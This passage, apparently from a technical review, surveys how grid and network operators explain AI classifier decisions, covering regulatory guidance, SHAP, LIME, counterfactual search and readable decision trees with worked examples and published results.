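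Ofgem placed this paragraph under pricing and trading, where its main concern is fair competition. For AI that controls physical equipment, such as batteries and automated cyber defences, Ofgem recommends risk assessment, guardrails that keep the system in a safe state, testing, and training for operators to recognise a malfunction and intervene. Explanation does not appear in any of the eight points of that advice, although the general advice on records still applies.

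Ofgem accepts the use of black boxes in paragraphs 6.22 to 6.25. It lists what people might want to know about a model's output, including the type of model, its training data, the features that most influenced the output, and what the model would have decided in other circumstances. The last two correspond to feature attribution and counterfactual explanation. Ofgem gives both as examples of what transparency can include but requires neither. A company that uses a black box has to reduce the added risk by other means, such as testing the system for accuracy and bias, checking outputs against reliable data or expert knowledge, and adding control measures. It then has to decide whether it can tolerate the remaining uncertainty.

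This permission is conditional, and Ofgem doubts that testing alone can satisfy the condition. It says that AI systems can be neither fully tested nor completely explained, and that it may be impossible to determine an AI component's overall uncertainty. It therefore expects much of the reliability to come from the surrounding system, including human supervisors, conventional safety equipment, and independent monitors such as a second AI model or a digital twin. For a grid security classifier, this might mean running a conventional simulation on a sample of the states it labels "secure" and withdrawing the tool if too many of those labels are wrong.

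### Advice from security agencies and NIST

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. They wrote it with other US agencies and with counterparts in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers tools that advise operators and small classifiers that run inside local controllers to detect anomalies.

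The agencies list lack of explainability as one of ten risks. They reason that if staff can't understand how a model reached a decision, they will struggle to diagnose and correct its errors or to audit the system. They say the effects are longer recovery times, more complex troubleshooting, lower availability and risks to physical safety. For example, if a classifier keeps labelling a healthy transformer as about to fail and gives no reason, engineers can't easily tell whether the transformer, a sensor or the model is at fault. They may have to take the transformer out of service while they investigate. These problems mostly concern support engineers and accident investigators. Operators have to decide whether to act on a label, which the agencies cover mainly under false alarms and overreliance on AI.

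The agencies advise companies to have their staff request that AI outputs include "clear and transparent documentation of decision-making processes". The same section, on staff training, suggests that staff learn to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. These checks work on any black box, but getting documentation depends on the supplier's cooperation, and the agencies don't define adequate documentation. A supplier might provide a general description of the model, a list of influential inputs for each alarm, or a paragraph of generated text, and these differ a good deal in how much they reveal about the calculation.

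NIST is planning more specific advice for critical infrastructure. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced work on a profile, which applies NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to a particular sector or use. The profile will help companies choose ways of managing AI risks and communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. The note describes what the profile will cover and asks for contributions, but sets no requirements.

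Sheh and Stanley list explainability among the sector's stringent requirements, along with deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output), graceful degradation (performance declines gradually in bad conditions instead of collapsing) and fail-safe operation. A classifier can have some of these properties without the others: once its developers have fixed its parameters, the waveform network described earlier will normally return the same probabilities for the same readings, but how it arrives at them remains obscure.

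Their examples of trustworthy systems also rely on different safeguards. A diagnostic assistant gives auditable reasons for its recommendations. A system for predicting and maintaining stability has verifiable performance guarantees, and a plant monitor checks for conditions outside the range in which its developers verified it. If the finished profile keeps this variety, a company could choose the safeguard that suits the tool. Requiring all three of every classifier would make the profile much harder to satisfy and would rule out many neural networks now in use or on trial.

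### What these texts allow

None of these texts prescribes a particular explanation method or bans black boxes from grids or networks. A company may add post-hoc explanations to a black box, and under Article 14 these could count among the available interpretation tools. Article 14 requires supervisors to interpret outputs correctly, which implies that explanations must not mislead them, but neither it nor Ofgem's advice on clear and accessible explanations sets a test of faithfulness. A supplier could therefore offer a readable but unfaithful explanation, and the buyer would have to discover this.

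Interpretable models are compatible with all of the texts, because a company that can follow a model's calculation can record it and show it to an auditor. No regulator here requires them. Ofgem and the security agencies come closest to a preference by advising companies to compare AI with established technology before adopting it, which may lead a company to choose a simpler tool.

The texts differ most on whether proven performance can replace explanation. Ofgem comes closest to allowing this, provided that the company controls the remaining risk and gives whatever explanation is proportionate. In the EU, test results alone will not be enough for a high-risk system, though the narrow reading of Article 13 could require little additional information. Articles 13 and 14 impose no such requirement on classifiers outside the high-risk category, which probably include most of those in telecommunications.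 A network company that builds explanation into its automation will therefore usually have reasons other than the AI Act's high-risk rules.

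## The case for explaining a black box after it decides

Because none of these rules bans black boxes, a company can choose a classifier for its accuracy and explain its decisions separately. This is the main attraction of post-hoc methods. Engineers can use a neural network that catches more faults than a simpler model they could read. If they later replace the network, they can keep the explanation software as long as the inputs stay the same.

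The argument is strongest for a model bought from a supplier. Occlusion, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search can all work from a model's outputs alone. A program changes the inputs, runs the classifier again and records how the score changes. The buyer needs permission to run the model many times on inputs it chooses, which a supplier may grant more readily than access to the parameters.

Supporters also point out that operators learn little from a label alone. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) argues that an anomaly score is rarely enough on its own, because the operator still has to work out whether the cause is a communications or controller problem, corrupted data, protocol misuse or physical stress on the grid. An explanation can narrow down the cause. According to *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids* (2026),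 a physical fault may change voltages, currents and relay states consistently, while an attack may leave electrical measurements that conflict with the communication logs. If the explanation shows that an alarm is based on such a conflict, the operator has a reason to call the security team before sending out a line crew.

### Occlusion

The earlier waveform example used occlusion, the simplest of the four methods. The program replaces one part of the input at a time with a neutral value, and the fall in the score measures how much that part mattered. An input with 20 parts needs 21 runs, one for the original and one for each part. Xiao and colleagues suggest the method for beam selection, in which a base station chooses the direction of its signal. The program would mask one candidate sector or frequency band at a time.

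Choosing the neutral value takes some knowledge of the subject. For a voltage waveform, a stretch of normal sine wave would be a better replacement than zeros, because a stretch of zeros looks like an interruption and the classifier may react to the zeros themselves.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, test classifiers of encrypted traffic for shortcuts, which are clues that predict the label in the test data but not in real networks. For example, a classifier may learn to recognise a mobile app by the timestamps in its packets, and fail once devices randomise them. To find shortcuts, they set a suspect field to zero, convert its absolute values to relative ones, or fill it with random values, and then measure how the classifier's performance changes. Because the test covers a whole dataset, it shows what the classifier relies on in general but doesn't explain why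 it raised a particular alarm.

Occlusion gives misleading totals when two inputs work together. The next method deals with this by testing the inputs in combination.

### SHAP and a worked example

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) produces feature attributions using the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. Here the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the classifier's score and its score at a baseline, which stands for a normal or average case.

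Suppose a classifier scores how likely a grid state is to be insecure and raises an alarm when the score reaches 0.50. Its two inputs are the loading of a major line and the reactive reserve, which is the spare equipment capacity available to hold up the voltage.

| Line loading | Reactive reserve | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.10 |
| High | Normal | 0.40 |
| Normal | Low | 0.30 |
| High | Low | 0.90 |

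The current state has high loading and low reserve, so the score is 0.90, a rise of 0.80 over the baseline. Occlusion would attribute 0.60 to loading (the fall from 0.90 to 0.30) and 0.50 to reserve (the fall from 0.90 to 0.40). These add up to 1.10, which is more than the total rise of 0.80.

SHAP adds the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect over the possible orders. Loading raises the score from 0.10 to 0.40 if it comes first and from 0.30 to 0.90 if it comes second. These gains of 0.30 and 0.60 average 0.45. Reserve adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, which averages 0.35. The two attributions sum to 0.80, the full rise in the score from 0.10 to 0.90.

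For *n* inputs, the attribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those inputs have their actual values. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. With two inputs, both weights are one half. The second bracket is how much the score changes when input *i* is added to the set.

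The attributions hide the interaction between the inputs. High loading alone adds 0.30 and low reserve alone adds 0.20, so if the effects were independent, the score would reach only 0.60. The other 0.30 appears only when both conditions hold, and SHAP gives each input half of it. An operator who reads "loading 0.45, reserve 0.35" can't tell that the combination is the main danger.

Suppose a second classifier scores 0.10 at baseline, 0.55 with high loading alone, 0.45 with low reserve alone and 0.90 with both. Its inputs do not interact, yet their attributions are the same as in the first classifier, 0.45 for loading and 0.35 for reserve. Restoring the reserve would lower the first classifier's score to 0.40 and clear the alarm, but it would lower the second's only to 0.55, and the alarm would remain. Software can also calculate interaction values for pairs of inputs, but 20 inputs have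 190 pairs, which is a lot to show an operator.

The exact calculation also grows quickly, since 20 inputs have more than a million combinations. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, tries a sample of combinations, fills in the absent inputs with values from a set of reference cases, and fits a linear formula to the resulting scores. It weights a combination with *s* of the *n* inputs present by

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

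where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* inputs from *n*. With 20 inputs, a combination with one input present gets a weight of 0.05, while one with ten present gets about a millionth. Combinations that are nearly empty or nearly full count most because they come closest to isolating a single input. For models made of decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to work much faster.

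### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single decision by fitting a surrogate model, a simple formula that approximates the black box near that input. It creates thousands of altered copies of the input, runs the black box on each, and fits the formula to the resulting scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The formula is usually a weighted sum of the input's features, and its weights serve as the explanation.

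Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, set out the calculation. If *f* is the black box, *x* the original input and *z* an altered copy, LIME looks for the simple formula *g* that minimises

Σ exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here d(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original, σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Ω(*g*) penalizes complicated formulas. Nanduri and colleagues use 5,000 altered copies for each explanation and check the fit by measuring how closely *g* reproduces *f* on those copies. A poor fit means *f* curves too sharply in that region for a straight line to describe it.

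LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same case, partly because LIME's weights describe how the score would respond to changes near the current state, while SHAP divides the difference between the score and a baseline score among the inputs. If a line is so overloaded that a few more megawatts make no difference to the score, LIME may give loading almost no weight while SHAP gives it the largest share.

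### Counterfactual search

In the two-input example, a counterfactual explanation would show the operator that the score would be 0.30 with normal loading, or 0.40 with normal reserve. Both scores are below the alarm threshold of 0.50, so the operator would know that either remedy would clear the alarm, which the attributions could not show.

With many inputs, a program has to search for such changes. Mohammadian, Van Boven and Baker (2025), in *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization*, start from a standard formula that looks for the altered input *c* minimising

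loss(f(c), y) + |x − c|

where *y* is the class the operator wants. The first term pushes *c* across the classifier's threshold, and the second keeps it close to the actual input *x*. Their version of the first term stops penalising *c* once it is safely past the threshold, because pushing the score all the way to 0 or 1 would require needlessly large changes.

The smallest change may be one the operator cannot make, such as cutting supply to a hospital. Mohammadian and colleagues therefore search for several counterfactuals at once and reward differences between them. Operators can also limit the changes, for example by ruling out cuts at particular places.

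### Results on power-grid data

Mohammadian and colleagues tested the method on two standard model grids, with 30 and 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). Their classifiers predicted whether any setting of the generators could meet a pattern of demand without overloading a line. They trained and tested the classifiers on 10,000 simulated patterns, half of them feasible. When a classifier labelled a pattern infeasible, the search generated changes in demand at particular buses, and a conventional solver then checked the result. The changes restored feasibility in every infeasible test case.

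The label showed an engineer only that the pattern would not work, while the counterfactual also showed where to change demand and by how much. In one example, the options were to cut 16.9 megawatts at bus 8 and 1.9 at bus 10, or to cut 28.4 at bus 8 and 2.9 at bus 16. The second option disconnects much more demand in total, but an operator might accept that if the customers at bus 10 were harder to disconnect.

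The proposed changes in demand were larger than necessary. On the smaller grid, the neural network's counterfactuals changed demand by 11.0 megawatts on average, compared with 5.3 for the solver's optimal ones. On the larger grid, the averages were 88.6 and 53.8. The search was much faster than the solver, taking 41 milliseconds instead of 234 with the neural network on the larger grid, but an operator with minutes to decide would hardly notice the difference. Mohammadian and colleagues expect the speed to matter more with a full alternating-current model, which makes the solver's problem much harder.

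Their results also weaken the premise that black boxes are more accurate. On the larger grid, the neural network labelled 86.3% of test patterns correctly, while a decision tree only four questions deep labelled 92.0% correctly. A pattern that the classifier wrongly labels feasible also never reaches the counterfactual search, so the operator gets no explanation in the cases where a warning would matter most.

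Nanduri and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to fault detection, using 12,001 records from a three-phase power system. Each record has three currents, three voltages and a label of normal or faulty. A neural network classified 99.0% of the test records correctly. The SHAP values, averaged over many records, were fairly even across the six measurements, ranging from 0.13 for the phase A current to 0.07 for the phase C current. An engineer can tell from this that the network does not depend on a single sensor, which is reassuring if one fails.

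Two records show the value and limits of the method. In each, the baseline score for a fault was 0.445 and the attributions summed to −0.45, so the score fell to about zero and the network output "no fault". This was correct for the first record, but the second was a real fault. In the missed fault, the phase B voltage raised the score by 0.11, but the phase C voltage lowered it by 0.21, and the three currents lowered it further. An engineer reviewing the failure would know to look at the phase C voltage first. The attributions would not have helped an operator watching live, because their total was the same as in the correct case.

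Engineers can also check attributions against physics. The thesis *Bridging the Gap* (Amin, 2026) uses SHAP to explain models that monitor the condition of machinery, including one that predicts wear in a pump's thrust bearing. Amin compared those explanations with the affinity laws, standard formulas that relate a pump's speed to its flow, pressure and power. A mismatch would give an engineer something specific to investigate, though it would not show whether the model or the explanation was wrong.

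Such checks are useful because it is easy to mistake an attribution for a fact about the grid. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) notes that SHAP and LIME describe associations inside a fitted model and do not by themselves establish causes. Yet *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that power engineers often treat inputs with high scores as critical parts of the system. If the loading of two parallel lines always rises together, a classifier may rely on only one of them, and its attributions would not show which line the company should reinforce.

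### Results on network alerts and radio signals

Security analysts at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia receive far more alerts than they can study. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on 60 days of these alerts from early 2022 to sort them into "important" and "irrelevant". The study used 20,000 groups of alerts, half in each class, and compared four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME.

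An analyst who sees the label "important" knows to look at an alert but not what to look for. The attributions can show, for example, that the network reacted to how often the detection rule normally fires, or to how little the alerts resembled earlier ones. Kalakoti and colleagues report strong agreement between the explanations and the five features that the university's analysts had named as most useful for judging alerts. This is encouraging, but people had labelled the training data, so a network that learned from those labels would tend to pick up the features people use.

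DeepLIFT performed best in this comparison. It traces a neural network's output back through its layers to the inputs, so it needs access to the inside of the network. A company that bought a sealed product would have to rely instead on methods that work from outputs alone.

Radio engineers have used attributions to find tampering. In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on a neural network that identifies how a transmitter encodes its signal. The attacker adds a disturbance too small to notice in a plot of the signal, and the network then mistakes a wideband FM signal, for example, for a digital scheme called 64QAM. Dong and colleagues approximated each signal sample's Shapley value for the correct scheme. Nearly all samples should support the correct scheme when there is no attack,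 but some of the values turn negative when there is one.

Unlike the wrong label, the negative values show which samples carry the misleading information. Dong and colleagues removed those samples and retrained the network on signals with the same samples missing. In their simulations, this made the network more accurate under attack than the other defences they tried. However, the theory behind the method concerns the score of the correct scheme, and an engineer knows the correct scheme in a simulation but not when a receiver picks up an unknown signal.

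### Turning attributions into sentences

A list of attributions is still hard to read in a control room. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) recommends telling a network administrator that a camera sent an unusual number of connection requests to many destinations, instead of reporting a high feature weight. Developers increasingly use large language models to write such sentences. Nanduri and colleagues give the language model the classifier's output, the most influential inputs, the direction of each input's effect and two reliability scores, then ask for about five short points that a non-specialist could follow.

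Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, tried this on a model that predicts the rate of transmission errors on a proposed route through an optical network. A language model explained each of 40 predictions twice, once from a simple prompt with SHAP values and once from a structured prompt that also included the interactions between inputs. Two experts judged 96.3% of the simple versions and 97.5% of the structured ones to be correct, a difference of one rating out of 80. The structured versions seemed more useful, scoring 4.38 out of 5 against 3.77, but both experts were researchers in explainable AI, not network operators.

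In one of their examples, a language model misinterpreted an attribution when putting it into words. The number of fibre spans on a route had an attribution of −0.0033, meaning that this route's number of spans lowered its predicted error rate. Given the simple prompt, the language model concluded that more spans tend to reduce errors. In fact, the prediction was low because the route had few spans. An engineer who followed the language model's explanation would choose routes with more spans and get a worse signal.

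People make similar mistakes. Nanduri and colleagues write that the contributions for their missed fault seemed to point to the fault class, when they summed to −0.45 in the other direction.

Language models also tend to make the evidence look more one-sided than it is. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models use SHAP values to explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. GPT-4o mini reported the direction of an input's effect correctly for 71.2% of inputs, the lowest share, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 98.6%, the highest. In 86% of the errors, the text presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". Some models invented a reason when none of the main inputs supported the decision.

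In a grid alarm, the equivalent would be a normal voltage reading listed among the signs of danger. The operator would think all the evidence agreed, when one of the main inputs had counted against the alarm. The data in this study were not about grids, and newer language models probably make fewer such errors. But the small models did much worse than the more expensive ones, and a company that keeps its operational data on its own computers may well choose a small one.

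Software can catch many of these mistakes. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a checking program extracts each input's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the SHAP table, and sends back corrections. But it would probably have passed the sentence about fibre spans, because the language model had copied the number and its sign correctly and only explained their meaning wrongly. The program also assumes the SHAP table is correct. Amin avoids language-model errors by using fixed rules to turn SHAP plots into text. The result is less fluent, but engineers can approve every possible sentence in advance.

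### The choice of baseline and nearby samples

Critics object that whoever sets up the explanation partly determines its content. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that Shapley values calculated from a single baseline are highly sensitive to the choice of baseline, and that tabular data rarely have a neutral one.

Suppose the engineers explain the two-input classifier's score using a typical evening peak as the baseline, when line loading is already high but reserve is normal. The baseline score is now 0.40, and the rise to explain is 0.50. Loading is the same in both states, so its attribution is zero and low reserve gets the full 0.50. Changing the baseline has switched the main cause on the operator's screen from loading to reserve, even though the grid state and the classifier have not changed.

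LIME has the same problem with its nearby samples. Suppose a line is at 104% of its loading limit, and the score rises steeply between 85% and 95% but is flat above that. Loading seems not to matter if the samples range from 100% to 108%, but seems to be a major cause if they range from 70% to 140%. LIME's explanations can also vary because the program draws the samples at random. Amin obtained two different LIME explanations for the same reading from a gas-turbine plant. SHAP explanations can also vary from run to run when the program samples combinations, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out, and they can change again when engineers retrain the model.

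Filling in absent inputs raises a further difficulty. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) distinguishes several ways to do it. Drawing values at random can produce impossible grid states, such as record demand with almost empty lines, and the classifier's scores for those states mean little. Drawing values that fit the known inputs avoids this, but it can give credit to an input the classifier ignores, merely because that input correlates with one it uses.

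Defenders reply that engineers know enough about grids and networks to make these choices sensibly. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) takes the reference cases for each anomaly from records with a similar context, so the software does not compare an unusual winter night with the average for the whole year. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), on neural networks that model physical systems, recommends choosing the baseline case by case and excluding physically impossible values, such as a density of zero. On two test problems, switching between two baselines did not meaningfully change the measured faithfulness of the explanations. *RelShap* (2026) likewise considers the effect of the choice of reference data negligible as long as they resemble the training data.

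These results address only part of the objection. Two equally faithful explanations can still give different causes, as the evening baseline shows, because one explains why this state is riskier than a quiet afternoon and the other explains why it is riskier than a normal evening. An operator at 5:40 p.m. probably wants the second. The condition in *RelShap* also fails when the grid changes, as it did in PJM's area during the pandemic, and that is when operators are most likely to look at the explanation.

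The company can therefore use domain knowledge to choose the baseline, if it decides in advance which question the explanation should address and displays the comparison next to the attributions, for example "compared with secure evenings this month". A buyer can specify the baseline in its contract so that the supplier does not pick the one that makes its product look most sensible. Randomness needs a different remedy. Fixing the random draw makes the software return the same explanation every time, but it also hides how much that explanation depends on the draw. Repeating the calculation with ten different draws and showing the spread would take longer but give the engineer more information.

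## The case for classifiers that people can read directly

Baselines and random draws cause problems only because a separate program produces the explanation. Operators don't need that program if they can follow the classifier's own calculation. The best-known case for this approach is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had worked for years on predicting equipment failures in New York's power grid.

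### Rudin's argument

The first argument for readable classifiers is that a post-hoc explanation can't match a black box on every input. If it did, the company could run the explanation and discard the black box. If a surrogate model agrees with the classifier on 90% of inputs, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the operator can't tell which explanations are wrong.

Even a surrogate that reproduces a classifier's labels may rely on different features. For example, a classifier might judge grid security from line loading, which peaks every evening. A surrogate that uses only the time of day could reproduce most of the labels and attribute them to the time, although time is not one of the classifier's inputs. Rudin gives the example of a criminal-risk score based on age and past offences. A surrogate could attribute the score to race, because race correlates with both.

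This objection is strongest against surrogates such as LIME. A counterfactual doesn't imitate the model, and anyone can check it by running the classifier on the changed input. Rudin instead objects that the smallest change may not be the easiest for the person who has to make it. SHAP's attributions can be exact for a given baseline, but they don't fully describe a classifier. In the earlier example, two different classifiers produced the same attributions.

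An experiment meant to support SHAP also illustrates Rudin's logic. Ahmad, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for power systems*, trained models to predict line flows on a nine-bus test grid from the output of two generators. Under the simplified physics they used, each extra megawatt at bus 2 changes the flow on one line by −0.3613 megawatts. They recovered the same number from the SHAP values. For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of input *i* is

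φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the input's weight in the model. SHAP is faithful here, but an engineer who could see the weights would have no use for it.

Rudin's next premise is that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes on structured data, that is, tables of quantities that are meaningful on their own, such as line loading or cable age. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple.

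Finding the simple one can be hard. Older programs build a decision tree one question at a time without reconsidering earlier choices, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would do. Newer programs look for the tree that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

A leaf is an end point of the tree, where the tree assigns a class. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

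Rudin concludes that if explanations can mislead and readable models are only slightly less accurate, high-stakes decisions should use readable models. Operators could also see what a readable model leaves out. For example, if a crew is working beside a line and a decision tree has no question about maintenance, the operator knows to account for the work separately.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A grid company could write this requirement into its tenders without waiting for a regulator. Suppliers may resist, because a customer who can read a five-question decision tree has little reason to keep paying for it.

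In network security, a readable classifier can also help attackers avoid detection if they learn its thresholds. If a decision tree raises the alarm at 30 failed logins a minute, an attacker who knows this can make 29 and continue the attack. Rudin doubts that models need secrecy to prevent gaming, because people who try to improve their score on a well-designed measure should really improve. That may hold for borrowers who pay off debts, but an attacker who stays below the threshold is still a threat. A security team can use a readable classifier, but it should keep the thresholds secret.

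### Predicting failures in New York's grid

Con Edison, New York City's power company, began working with Columbia University in 2004 to predict failures from its historical records. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that ranks more than 1,000 feeders, the high-voltage cables that carry power from substations to neighbourhoods, by their risk of failure. The system went online in July 2008 and built a new model every four hours. By then, 60% of failures occurred on the 15% of feeders it ranked as most at risk, up from less than 30% in 2005.

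Con Edison added the ranking to a tool in its main control centres. When a feeder failed, the company's existing software already calculated which further failure would do the most damage. The new ranking showed operators which feeders were most likely to fail next, so they could concentrate on feeders high on both lists.

A second project ranked manholes by their risk of fire or explosion, to help decide which to inspect and repair first. *On Combining Machine Learning with Decision Making* (2011) reports that Con Edison could use such models to schedule this work in Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx. In a blind test on 27,212 manholes in the Bronx, the 10% ranked most at risk included 8 of the 18 that had a serious event in 2009. That is more than four times the number expected by chance, though 18 events is a small sample. Only about one in 340 of the top-ranked manholes had a serious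 event that year, so the ranking was useful for deciding which manholes to inspect first, but nearly all warnings based on it would have been false.

In *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City*, Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues (2014) write that black-box models were "not useful nor convincing" with data as complex as the grid's. Engineers at Con Edison used a tool called the "report card", which listed the records behind each manhole's rank. One manhole in Chinatown had 14 trouble tickets, had been the source of the trouble in ten of them, and contained cables installed between 1931 and 2004. Before the tool existed, compiling such a case took days.

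The engineers also contributed ideas to the models. One suspected that minor incidents at a manhole predicted serious ones, and the data confirmed this. *Reactive point processes* (2015) describes a later model based partly on another of their hypotheses, that one failure temporarily raises the risk of more. That model predicted failures better than the methods then in use.

Rudin treats this work as evidence on accuracy. On the same data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. Some of the early systems made perfect predictions only because errors in the recorded times made consequences of a failure seem to come before it. An engineer who can see that a model relies on such a record may catch the mistake.

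The New York models were not fully readable, however. The manhole ranking was a weighted sum, but its developers had created hundreds of candidate inputs, and its training labels came from a separate classifier that used at least 5,000 variables to sort trouble tickets into serious and minor events. The feeder system used about 300 inputs and produced a new model every four hours, too often for anyone to review each one. Its developers instead added up the weights by category, which omitted details but showed, for example, that recent voltage disturbances had the most influence in both hot and snowy weather.

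### Decision trees for grid security

Power engineers were using readable classifiers well before the New York project. *An artificial intelligence framework for online transient stability assessment of power systems* (Wehenkel, Van Cutsem and Ribbens-Pavella, 1989) proposed learning rules from examples in advance and applying them to the live grid. Transient stability is the ability of generators to stay in step after a sudden shock such as a short circuit. The rules explicitly related stability to measurable properties of the grid, so engineers could also use them to see what was driving the risk.

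To build such a tree, engineers simulate a fault in thousands of different grid states and label each one secure or insecure based on the outcome. A program then tries questions, such as whether imports exceed 1,400 megawatts, and picks the one that best separates secure from insecure states. It repeats this within each group until further questions barely improve the separation. Wehenkel and Pavella found in 1991 that the rules for choosing questions and for stopping largely determine the tree's shape and performance.

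Here is an invented tree for a region that imports power. Reactive reserve is in megavars. The percentages show how often each verdict was right in the simulations.

1. Are imports above 1,450 megawatts? If yes, go to question 3. If no, go to question 2.
2. Is the reactive reserve below 150 megavars? If yes, **insecure** (86%). If no, **secure** (99%).
3. Is the reactive reserve below 400 megavars? If yes, **insecure** (96%). If no, go to question 4.
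4. Is the region's largest power plant running? If yes, **secure** (92%). If no, **insecure** (80%).

Suppose that at 5:40 p.m. imports are 1,520 megawatts, the reserve is 310 megavars and the plant is running. Imports are above 1,450, so the operator goes to question 3. The reserve is below 400, so the verdict is "insecure" whether or not the plant is running.

The operator can also find remedies in the tree. Cutting imports by 70 megawatts leads to question 2 and a "secure" verdict that was right 99% of the time. Adding 90 megavars of reserve leads to question 4 and a "secure" verdict that was right 92% of the time. The tree also shows that the reserve needed depends on imports, an interaction that SHAP's attributions would not show. Both remedies put the grid at a threshold, though, where errors are probably more common than the percentages suggest, so the operator should confirm the choice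 in a simulator.

Wehenkel, Pavella and colleagues (1994), in *Decision Tree Based Transient Stability Method*, tested decision trees on the French high-voltage grid with two co-authors from the national power company. They examined the size and readability of the trees, and whether one tree could cover several possible faults. They concluded that the method showed real promise for utilities, which does not mean it was in service. In a Danish case study, Liu, Rather and colleagues (2013), in *Importance Sampling Based Decision Trees for Security Assessment*, proposed using trees to show operators the most important properties of the system and guide their emergency actions.

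The Churchill Falls hydroelectric plant in Labrador, Canada, has an automatic system that disconnects generators and customers after extreme faults. To tune it, engineers ran many simulations from grid snapshots collected over five years and used decision trees to find settings that would disconnect fewer generators without reducing protection. The engineers had time to examine the trees' rules before a fault, and no operator had to read a tree during one.

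### Converting a neural controller into a tree

Telecommunications researchers have tried to extract a readable model from a black box that already works well. In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed Metis, a method that turns some neural network controllers into decision trees. One of these controllers schedules traffic in a data centre. Another chooses among six quality levels for the next few seconds of a streamed video, which is the same kind of task as assigning one of six labels.

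The conversion has four steps:

1. **Collect examples.** The neural network runs as usual while the program records each situation and the network's choice. A tree trained on these records will sometimes drift into situations that the network would have avoided. The network then takes over, its choices there become new examples, and the program retrains the tree.

2. **Emphasise the choices that matter.** The program samples each situation *s* in proportion to V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the total reward expected if the network stays in control, and min Q(s, a) is the reward expected after the worst possible next action. If a video is about to stall, these might be 50 and 10, a difference of 40. If plenty of video is already stored, they might be 50 and 48. The first situation would then appear 20 times as often in the training data.

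3. **Prune.** The program removes branches that add little. The video tree could have up to 1,000 leaves, and cutting it to 200 lowered performance by less than 0.6%.

4. **Deploy.** The tree replaces the neural network.

After the last step, the tree classifies inputs in place of the neural network, so its tests are the actual calculation rather than a post-hoc explanation. If the network still did the classifying, the tree would be a surrogate and could describe the network inaccurately. Engineers face the same risk when they use trees to audit traffic classifiers.

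The trees performed within 2% of the original neural networks. In the data centre, the neural network took 62 milliseconds to make a decision, long enough for many short transfers to finish. The tree was about 27 times faster, which gives a network company a reason to use it even if nobody reads it.

Converting the neural network into a tree also helped Meng and colleagues correct a fault. On a steady connection that suited the second-highest video quality, the network chose that quality only 0.4% of the time and switched repeatedly between a higher and a lower one. The tree reproduced this fault. Meng and colleagues then added more examples of the rarely chosen quality levels to the training data, and the new tree outperformed the original network by about 1% on average.

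These results complicate Rudin's argument a little. Meng and colleagues say it is difficult to reach the same performance by training a simple model from scratch, so building a readable model may require training a black box first. Rudin accepts black boxes for that kind of exploratory work, as long as they are not the final product.

Metis has an important limitation for security teams. Some intrusion detectors use recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one part of the traffic to the next. An ordinary decision tree has no such memory, and Meng and colleagues say it cannot faithfully reproduce these detectors. They also tested only controllers that were small by the standards of other fields.

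Xiao and colleagues' 2026 survey covers several other readable forms that researchers have tried, including soft decision trees, which give weight to both branches at each question instead of following only one. But Xiao and colleagues find that most work on explaining wireless AI has applied methods designed for images or language, with little attention to what the quantities mean in radio terms.

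### The cost in accuracy

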